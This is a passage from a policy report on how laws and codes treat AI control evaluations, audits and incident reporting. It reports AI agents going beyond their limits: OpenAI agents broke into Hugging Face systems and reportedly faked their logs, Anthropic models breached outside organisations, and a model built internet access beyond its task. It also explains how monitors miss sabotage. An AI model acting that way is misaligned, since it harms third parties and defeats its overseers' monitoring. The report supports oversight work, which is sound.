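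The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm that hires such experts could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings.

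The auditor's report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and give "a detailed assessment" of internal controls. In auditing, internal controls are a company's processes for making sure staff follow its policies, such as rules on who can approve a model's access to live systems. They are different from the safeguards that AI control refers to, although some measures will be both.

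Still, an auditor can examine control evidence in three ways. If the framework promises a control evaluation, the auditor checks that it took place. If a transparency report summarises the result, the auditor can compare the summary with the log. The audited section also prohibits misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, so a public claim that safeguards stop 97% of attacks gives the auditor a reason to ask for the records behind it. If the developer has made no promises, reports or claims about control, the auditor has little to examine.

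The statute entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These limits are reasonable for descriptions of attacks but would be obstructive for a log of 400 results, because an auditor who cannot write down the counts can hardly check the miss rate.

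Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. On request, the two authorities get access to the report "with redactions", so a private auditor may see more than either of them. The act also exempts unredacted reports in the authorities' possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the authorities to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. According to Morrison Foerster, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor's finding that a developer ignored its own framework would be an obvious starting point for such a case.

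Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Under the act, a model counts as deployed only when third parties can use it, so the rule sets no clear retention period for models used only internally. A developer auditing an internal coding model should choose its own fixed period.

The Code does not require a comparable yearly audit. Measure 8.1 lists third-party auditors among those who may provide assurance to a signatory's board, but only "if available".

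### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that regulate outside checkers. The first, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set the application requirements and the rules for granting and suspending designations.

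Designated organisations must manage conflicts of interest and must not depend on the company they assess for operations or management. They may accept payment at market rates if it does not depend on the result. An organisation with the right staff could run a control evaluation and judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which is more than an Illinois auditor has to do.

But the statute expressly does not require companies to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no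 such commission, but it does provide for working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to help identify standards. These groups could still produce a standard for testing safeguards.

The prospect of a lawsuit may give developers one practical reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present an independent test of its monitoring to the court, and the plaintiff could point out what the test left out.

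The second bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must establish a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A registered auditor must give the company a signed report and must not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. It must also turn down work if a financial or other relationship would be expected to impair its objectivity. People can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the matter to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because their own board supervises them.

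External evaluators should check whether they will need to register as auditors. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Because SB 53 binds developers to the promises in their frameworks, a test of promised monitoring could arguably fall within this definition. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a small research group that tests safeguards could count as an auditor.

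### Embedded evaluators and other voluntary checks

In September 2026 some developers offered more access than any of these laws requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

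Embedded evaluators could read the test plan before the first run, notice when a team discards a bad result, and watch a model's internal use months before any release, all of which visitors could miss. They might therefore be best placed to check a control evaluation, particularly for a model that the AI Act may not yet cover. No statute fixes their access or their right to publish, so their contracts will determine whether they test safeguards, judge them or only observe.

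Working inside a company also threatens an evaluator's independence. An evaluator who relies on the developer for computers, access and a desk may have trouble showing that it has no "operational" dependence, as the Code requires of external evaluators. A signatory that wants to count embedded evaluators towards Appendix 3.5 should ensure that another organisation employs and pays them, and that the developer cannot end their access because of what they find.

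Later that month, six technology companies signed the nonbinding White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble the Illinois audit more than a control evaluation, because an auditor can review internal controls without attacking them.

A separate federal review is harder still for outsiders to assess. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports his executive order of 2 June. The letter objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials have good reasons to keep test details secret, but those reasons don't apply to the criteria. When a developer says its model went through federal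 review, outsiders can't know whether anyone tested the safeguards unless the criteria are public.

A developer can give a voluntary commitment legal force by writing it into its frontier AI framework. The framework should specify whether the evaluators may attack the safeguards, which models they may examine and what they may publish.

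## Updating the evidence after model changes and incidents

An outside check confirms a miss rate only for the model and safeguards it examined, and developers often change both. Any change to the internal coding model or its safeguards could mean that the confirmed rate no longer applies.

| Change | Why the old miss rate may be wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The model may be better at sabotage than the original attackers | Fresh attempts with the new model as attacker |
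| New tools | The model can cause harm in ways that nobody tried | Attempts that use the new tools |
| Wider access | The model can cause harmful outcomes that the test left out | The new outcomes, each counted separately |
| Changed monitor | It may miss attempts that the old one caught | The stored attempts, then fresh ones |
| More work for reviewers | Busy reviewers may miss more | Human review at the new workload |

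Replaying stored attack attempts takes little work and can show that a new monitor is worse than the old one. But because the attempts come from the old attacker, replaying them can't show that a new model is better at getting past the monitor.

Few developers could repeat a 400-attempt test after every small update, but a smaller test can help them decide when they need the full one. Suppose the true miss rate was 1%. After each update, the team makes 100 fresh attempts and repeats the full evaluation if 3 or more get through. The small test will trigger a full one about 88% of the time if the miss rate has risen to 5%, and about 8% of the time if it is still 1%. The small test can't replace the full one, because even 100 attempts without a miss would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate.

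Evidence can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 illustrates. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 5 July that agents under evaluation had compromised an internal software service. It restricted the service over two days and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents used a different flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Both the safeguard and the model had changed. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of this activity during the weeks when agents were already misusing the service. A test of an earlier version might therefore have missed what the model had since learned.

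### When the Code requires an updated Model Report

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the signatory listed as ending its justification has occurred;
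- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training or new tools;
- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations, materially improve evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is inaccurate.

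The general rule covers a changed safeguard if the justification depends on that safeguard, but the examples don't include this case, so a signatory could dispute whether the change is material. It can avoid the dispute by listing "we replace the monitor" among its own conditions, because the first example then covers the change.

The last two examples can require an update even when the signatory has changed nothing. If researchers publish a much better way of attacking monitors, an old miss rate may no longer be good evidence. The measure also doesn't limit "a similar model" to the signatory's own models, so a break-in by one company's agents could require a competitor to reconsider its report.

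A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the full risk assessment and the update before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. This looser rule applies, for example, when a signatory gives an internal coding model access to more live systems and customers never receive the change. The signatory must then give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of confirming it, though the extension of up to 15 business days for a first report can also apply.

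A signatory must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The new version has to draw on a full risk assessment and include a changelog, so the signatory can't simply change the date. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
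- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every identified risk.

The first exception is a poor fit for control evidence because it depends only on the model. A signatory could replace its monitor, halve its review staff and still meet the exception's wording. It would then have to update the report only if it accepted that these changes had materially undermined its justification. An official who receives no update after six months should therefore ask whether the safeguards, as well as the model, have changed.

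### Modified models and yearly reviews in the states

California and New York have no equivalent of the six-month rule. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but AGORA's copy of the law does not define the phrase. Instead, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The New York State Senate's text has the same rule.

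The rule concerns modified models that third parties can use, so it does not cover a new monitor or wider access for a model used only inside the company. Both states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". This is a review of the framework document, so a developer could decide that the wording is still suitable and keep relying on a control evaluation from two years earlier.

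The developer can close this gap by committing to retests in the framework. For example, it could promise to repeat the control evaluation before the model gains write access to another live system, within 30 days of replacing the monitor, and at least every six months. The state could then enforce those commitments. Without them, the main legal check on an old miss rate is the ban on misleading statements, which applies only if the developer keeps making claims based on that rate.

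### Deadlines for reporting incidents

An incident can undermine a safety case faster than a planned change can, and it may also start a reporting deadline.

| | The Code (Commitment 9) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | Serious incidents to which its model directly or indirectly led | "Critical safety incidents" | The same, with the same definition |
| When the clock starts | When the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
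| Main deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration of model weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Other deadlines | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, on the same condition |
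| First report | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role and the response | Date, reasons it qualifies, a short statement, and whether it involved internal use | The same as California |
| Follow-up | Every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendment | Optional amendment |

The 24-hour reports go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives the other reports. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries through one confidential channel, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

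The Code's reports are much more useful than California's for judging safeguards, because they must eventually include a root cause analysis that covers "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". A California report could comply without naming the safeguard that failed.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. The two states define a "critical safety incident" through four categories. Two require death or bodily injury, caused in one by unauthorized access to a model's weights (including changing or copying them) and in the other by loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the signatory would have five days to report it under the Code, but none of these three categories would apply.

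The remaining category requires no harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The conduct must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception suits control evaluations well. When a test team instructs a model to hide sabotage from a monitor, it has designed the test to elicit that behaviour, so if the monitor misses 6 of 200 attempts, those misses are not reportable incidents. Without the exception, developers would have a reason to avoid testing.

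The exception for evaluations is narrower than some reporting suggests, however. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category. It also describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the words "this behavior" limit the exception to tests of deceptive subversion. The exception also applies only to the deception category, so a developer would have to report an evaluation in which a model's loss of control injured someone.

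A model can also do more than the testers asked. KQED recounts an April test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had clearly elicited the escape, but it is debatable whether the exception would cover deception during the extra steps. Specifying in the test plan which behaviour the team wants and where it must stop would help settle such a dispute and make it harder for a developer to relabel an incident as a test afterwards.

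### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Cal OES, the responsible California office, decided that the break-in was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In Mission Local's account, neither Snow nor the spokesperson said which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

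In July, Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026) applied the definition to the incident. They ruled out the three categories that require harm and were unsure about the deception category, because the agents had bypassed restrictions but nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide this. They thought the evaluation exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, since the incident injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

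Evidence published since Snow spoke strengthens the case for deception. Sixteen days after his remarks, Mission Local reported that METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, had found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did this to keep OpenAI from noticing what they were doing, it would very likely count as a deceptive technique against monitoring.

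The exception still doesn't seem to apply. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with some safeguards switched off invites a model to break through barriers, including those around the test. But "this behavior" in the exception refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and the model's task was to find flaws in assigned software.

The remaining question is whether the conduct demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk, so the harm need not have occurred. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls when safeguards are insufficient. That supports treating the risk as higher than people had believed. The opposing argument is that a path from this break-in to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, remains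 speculative. Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it doesn't establish that incidents during evaluations are never reportable.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have changed the result even if the state's law had been in force, because that law uses the same definition. Arnold and Llerena point out that Illinois does too.

The Code's category is a much better match because it names cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, requires no deception, and has no exception for evaluations. If it applied, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after the company linked its agents to the attack. A public announcement would not have replaced that report. An internal-only research model drove most of the attack, so OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not cover that model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the argument would fail for any participating model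 already on the EU market. By early December the Commission had made no formal finding on the question.

One could also argue for an earlier deadline. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the internal service, which had already suffered an outage. If that was a serious breach in its own right, and the responders already suspected a model, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. OpenAI could reply that a contained compromise of its own research tools was not serious, and the text of Commitment 9 does not make clear how serious a breach must be.

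### Anthropic's three breaches

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes Anthropic's Claude models as having broken out of their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. In the fuller accounts, a testing partner mistakenly gave the model real internet access, which suggests that "broken out" is too strong. The difference matters in California because a model that uses a connection someone left open has not necessarily deceived anyone or subverted a control.

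On those facts, the incidents do not fall within the deception category, so the evaluation exception need not be considered. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents, but it does not attribute that conclusion to a specific official decision on Anthropic. New evidence that a model recognised the mistake and hid what it was doing would reopen the question.

The breaches look reportable under the Code, subject to the same doubt about which models the Act covers. Unauthorised entry to three organisations' systems is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, even if the model treated the targets as part of an exercise. The due date for the report depends on when Anthropic learned that its models were involved. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, about three months before the disclosure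 on 30 July. Every deadline starts only when the developer has some form of knowledge of the incident, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly can go months without reporting anything and still not miss a deadline.

### What the incidents did to earlier claims

Neither set of incidents disproves every claim the companies had made about their safeguards. OpenAI's agents were running without the cyber safeguards and automatic review that protect its public products, and the technical report argues that OpenAI's production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A miss rate measured for those guardrails could therefore still be accurate. But the incident gives an assessor reason to ask that the guardrails be tested on new attempts based on what the agents did.

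Claims about isolation and monitoring during research fared much worse. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The alert counts as a miss because it did not stop the activity. OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, eleven days after agents had regained internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

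CBS News reports that California's lawsuit uses the same history to challenge OpenAI's public assurances about its testing. A compliance lead should therefore review old public statements as soon as an incident contradicts them.

The independent investigation can't restore confidence in the safeguards, because it did not assess them. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They also studied only a short period, which Mission Local gives as 26 June to 13 July and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Their findings on how the agents behaved can help a test team design more realistic attempts to get past safeguards, but OpenAI would need a new control evaluation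 to show that the repaired safeguards work.

Anthropic's misconfigured tests undermine a different claim, that models are isolated at testing partners, unless someone has checked each partner's setup.

### Near misses

A near miss can mean that a safeguard caught a harmful attempt, or that a safeguard failed but no serious harm followed. A developer should record these separately, because the second kind is evidence against the safeguard. In late May, after the safeguard had already failed, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages through the internal service. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

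When a safeguard catches a sabotage attempt in real use, that is evidence that the safeguard works, but also that the model is more dangerous than assumed. Suppose the developer's safety case gave a 2% chance that the coding model would ever attempt sabotage and a 5% chance that an attempt would succeed, for a combined risk of 0.1%. If the monitor then catches an attempt and investigators rule out an honest mistake, the developer can no longer use the 2%. The risk estimate for this model rises to about 5%, fifty times the original figure.

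Caught attempts also suggest how many the developer may have missed. If safeguards caught c attempts and their miss rate is m, the expected number of missed attempts is:

c × m / (1 − m)

For 12 caught attempts and a miss rate of 1%, the expected number of missed attempts is 0.12, so there were probably none. At a miss rate of 20%, the rate for the weakest kind of sabotage in the earlier test, the expected number is 3, and the developer should search its records for missed attempts. The calculation assumes that real attempts resemble those in the test. Having no known misses does not show that the miss rate is zero, because an undetected attempt would not appear in the count.

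Near misses are a ground for updating the Model Report under Measure 7.6 of the Code. Measure 9.2 requires a serious incident report to include patterns in near misses that may be connected to the incident. Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

The state laws do not use the term, but their deception category may cover some caught attempts. It applies to a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, whether or not the model succeeds. If a monitor catches the coding model disguising a change to security logging during ordinary work, the evaluation exception does not apply. The developer could argue that the catch shows its safeguards work and the risk has not increased. An official could answer that the incident shows the model will try to subvert controls. Whether the developer must report then depends on how much this evidence raises the estimated risk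 of a catastrophe, so the developer needs to record its reasoning within the reporting period, even if it decides not to file.

The record should include the model version, what the model attempted, which safeguard stopped it, how long that took, and what would have happened if that safeguard had failed. If the control evaluation never included that kind of attempt, the team should add it and retest. Blocking only the route the model used is not enough, as OpenAI found on 8 July.

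## Legal wording and guidance that would make control evaluations count

The law often leaves a developer to decide whether to retest its safeguards after a near miss. The Code effectively requires a control evaluation when a signatory relies on safeguards that its model might try to defeat, but it never uses the term and may not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use. California and New York hold a developer only to the tests it promises, and it can promise none. Officials could close some of these gaps with guidance or rules, but others need a new law.

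### Who can change the rules

| Instrument | Who holds the power | Timetable | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | European Commission, under Article 96 of the AI Act | None | Meetings with signatories, and a Commission report on another part of the Code |
| Revision of the Code | AI Office organises it under Article 56; signatories choose whether to accept it | The drafters suggested about every two years | July 2025 text still in use |
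| Technical standard | Commission requests it under Article 40; European standards bodies write it | None for this subject | No known standard for control evaluations |
| New York rules | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No known rule on control evaluations |
| California's review | Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027, then every year | Not yet due |
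| New legislation | EU, federal or state legislators | None | New York bill on minimum standards, introduced in May 2026 |

The quickest option would be for the AI Office to issue guidance confirming that Appendix 3.3 calls for a control evaluation when a signatory relies on safeguards against its own model. Under Recital (i) of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute copy, signatories should interpret the safety chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with" AI Office guidance. Guidance can't create a duty that the Act lacks, and a court could read the law differently, but a signatory that ignored the guidance would have trouble defending that choice.

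The AI Office could try out such wording in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, signatories set up the taskforce, which the office chairs, to help them apply the Code coherently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting. At the fourth, on 17 July 2026, participants discussed how information about models' real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Testing safeguards against a hostile model would be a natural subject for a later meeting.

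The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a useful model for more detailed guidance. Published on 28 October, it interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It works from the wording, context and purpose of each measure, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist. A similar report on Appendix 3.3 could explain what "subverted" safeguards are and how a signatory should test for them. It would be advice, though, and signatories shouldn't assume it has the force of official guidelines.

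Arab48 reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, spoke of using recommendations from the 60-member Scientific Panel and of advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Advice on time would matter a great deal for control evaluations, since a team with three days may find very little.

A revision of the Code could go further and write the test into the measures. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases. Signing is voluntary, so the Code could lose signatories if providers disliked a revision.

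A technical standard would be a good place for the details of the method, such as how to count refused instructions or report a miss rate. A harmonised European standard would carry a presumption of compliance, and signatories may also be able to rely on international standards under recital (d) of the Code. A standard would also matter in California and New York, where large developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach standards and best practices.

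New York's office has less room to make rules on control evaluations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the office may make rules to implement the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". A rule requiring developers to report their attempts, misses and testing time would easily fit that wording. A rule requiring them to run the test is harder to justify, because a developer could argue that the legislature invited the office only to require more information.

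California's review process is weaker still, because the Department of Technology recommends changes only to the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. It has no mandate to propose control evaluations in that review, so the legislature would have to act. In the EU, too, only an amendment to the AI Act could settle whether its duties cover a model that never reaches the market, because neither guidance nor the Code can extend the Act.

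### What earlier bills included

Legislators have considered stronger duties several times. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to requiring tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the June version. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to write a protocol identifying tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028, the developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing the model.

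That version stated the outcome and let the developer choose the tests, subject to an outside check. It also counted "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a reportable incident if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Unlike SB 53's deception category, this did not require a model to deceive anyone.

The veto is weaker evidence against these duties than it looks. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment or with sensitive data. The passages of his message quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) call for safety protocols and don't criticise the audit or the shutdown duty. A duty to test safeguards would answer part of his objection if the duty depended on what a model can do and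 which systems it can reach.

SB 53 was always meant to be narrower, but it lost several useful provisions before it became law. The table compares the July 2025 text, including amendments the bill's author had accepted in committee, with the enacted law.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe each subject "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
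| Internal use | Describe "testing procedures" for the risk, including models that circumvent oversight | Describe the approach to the risk |
| Reproducibility | Explain how far outsiders could reproduce tests of mitigations | No such requirement |
| Third-party evaluators | Disclose their access and time, their independence, and limits on their work or reporting | Disclose the extent of their involvement |
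| Internal-use assessments | Publish them | Send the state a confidential summary |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can promptly shut down copies of models it owns and controls | No such requirement |
| Audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

Disclosure requirements are not always easy to pass. The committee stressed that the shutdown provision, unlike SB 1047, would only require developers to disclose whether they had the ability to carry out a shutdown, but the provision was still cut. The text does not show who asked for each cut, so the reason may have had little to do with shutdown itself.

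The lost wording on testing is more encouraging because it gives legislators a starting point. Its reference to "testing procedures" for a model that circumvents oversight comes close to describing a control evaluation. New York's office could also adopt the disclosures about third-party evaluators almost unchanged, since they concern reporting.

Another good feature of the proposed California audit was that the auditor would have identified any part of the developer's protocol that was too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. Each year, the auditor would have criticized a framework that promised only "appropriate oversight".

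The audit requirement and the main safety standard were removed from New York's RAISE Act at different stages. As introduced, the bill required an outside auditor. According to MultiState, an amendment removed that requirement before the final version. The California committee's July 2025 analysis still described the audit as part of the bill, but it linked to an earlier text. The legislature passed the safety standard, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's negotiated amendments then removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

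New York's legislators were therefore willing to require a specific outcome from developers, but the governor was not. Audit requirements failed in California and New York, but Illinois has since enacted a yearly audit, so they are politically possible. So far, it has been easier to enact an audit of developers' promises than a legal limit on risk.

Besides the Code, the EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which is a useful guide to how drafters treat new methods. According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, which compares the December 2025 draft with the final text, the drafters made forensic detection of AI content optional because the technique was not mature enough. They also let signatories use alternative marking techniques if they can prove that these work equally well.

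### Naming the test or stating the outcome

A law could require developers to run a control evaluation. Alternatively, it could require them to show that their safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to defeat them, and let developers choose the method. Each approach has a serious weakness.

A named test is easier to enforce because an official can see immediately when a file doesn't contain one. If developers all follow the same format, the official can also compare their results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that, without such a format, providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and their methods, baselines and reporting differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Control evaluations have the same problem, because a 3% miss rate can become 10% if the developer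 leaves out attempts that could never have worked.

A rule that states only the required outcome leaves room for better methods. Researchers published the first work on AI control only in 2023, and a statute that described today's test in detail could still be in force after the test became obsolete. But under such a rule, a developer could analyze its monitor only on paper and claim that this shows the required outcome. Officials would then have to argue about the method in every case, which would be a lot of work for the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

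Recital (f) of the Code offers a way to combine the two. It treats more efficient methods as advances in the state of the art if providers can demonstrate that they achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". The recital does not directly excuse providers from any measure, but the Code's evaluation duties require state-of-the-art methods, so a method that advances the state of the art should usually satisfy those duties.

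The word "demonstrate" in the recital is important because a provider can't show that another method is equally good without some measure of how often a hostile model would succeed. A provider that wants to replace most of its red-team attempts with an automated analysis of the monitor could run both on the same safeguards and check whether the analysis finds the weaknesses that the attackers found. If the attackers find four weaknesses and the analysis finds one, the analysis is not as good as the red-teaming it would replace.

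It is therefore best for the law to state the required outcome and for guidance to name a control evaluation as the normal way to show that a developer has achieved it. Developers could use another method, but the burden would be on them to prove that it tested the same safeguards against the same harms at least as well. Officials could update the guidance without waiting for legislators.

That arrangement only partly answers the objection that the method is immature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that, during consultation on the California working group's report, commenters pointed to an immature market for third-party evaluation and a lack of evaluation standards. The committee responded by delaying the audit until 2030 so the market could grow. SB 1047 had similarly delayed its audit until 2028. Delay makes sense for a duty that depends on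 outside evaluators while there are too few of them, but less sense for a developer's own tests, because the developer already has the model, the safeguards and the engineers who understand them.

Legislators could begin by requiring only reports. For the first year, a developer would state whether it had run a control evaluation and, if so, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and how long the testers worked. Legislators could then add a duty to test once officials had seen what good practice looked like. The drawback is that a developer could lawfully report during the first year that it had tested nothing.

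Naming a specific test also encourages developers to prepare only for that test. If guidance listed 20 kinds of sabotage, engineers would tune the monitor to those 20 and neglect the rest. Guidance should therefore list the harms and let the testers choose the attacks. The AI Office could also keep a few of its own attacks unpublished and use them when it evaluates a model.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Suppose a test needs four people for 20 business days at $2,000 per person per day. It would cost $160,000, excluding computing and reviewers' time, or about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Testing five harms separately and repeating every test four times a year would raise that to $3.2 million, or 0.64%. Delay could cost more, because a model would sit idle for a month before each new use.

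The cost would be harder on smaller EU providers because the AI Act has no revenue threshold, but the Code offers some relief. Recital (h) allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, recital (e) encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and recital (c) lets them reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Shared test tools would cut the cost considerably, although each provider would still have to attack its own safeguards.

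### Five illustrative clauses

The five clauses below were drafted for this report and don't come from any law or bill. In these clauses, "listed harm" means a harm that a model could cause by its own actions, such as loss of control under the Code or a catastrophe caused by a model that evades its developer's control under the state laws. Harm from people misusing a model needs other tests.

The definition could read:

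> "Control evaluation" means a test in which a model, or people or other models standing in for it, try to cause a stated harmful outcome while the safeguards run as in ordinary use. The evaluators record how often the safeguards fail to stop an attempt or catch it in time.

The words "acting in its place" allow for a model that refuses to attack or holds back. "As they would in ordinary use" rules out a monitor made more sensitive for the test, and "in time" excludes alerts that arrive after the damage is done.

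A shorter definition, such as "adversarial testing of a model's safeguards", would be too broad. A developer could meet this definition by hiring people to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers, and could report good results without any evidence about whether its own model could sabotage the company's code.

The trigger decides who has to run the test and when:

> Before using a model, a developer must complete a control evaluation for each listed harm, unless it can show that, with every safeguard removed, either the model could not cause the harm or the developer would accept the risk.

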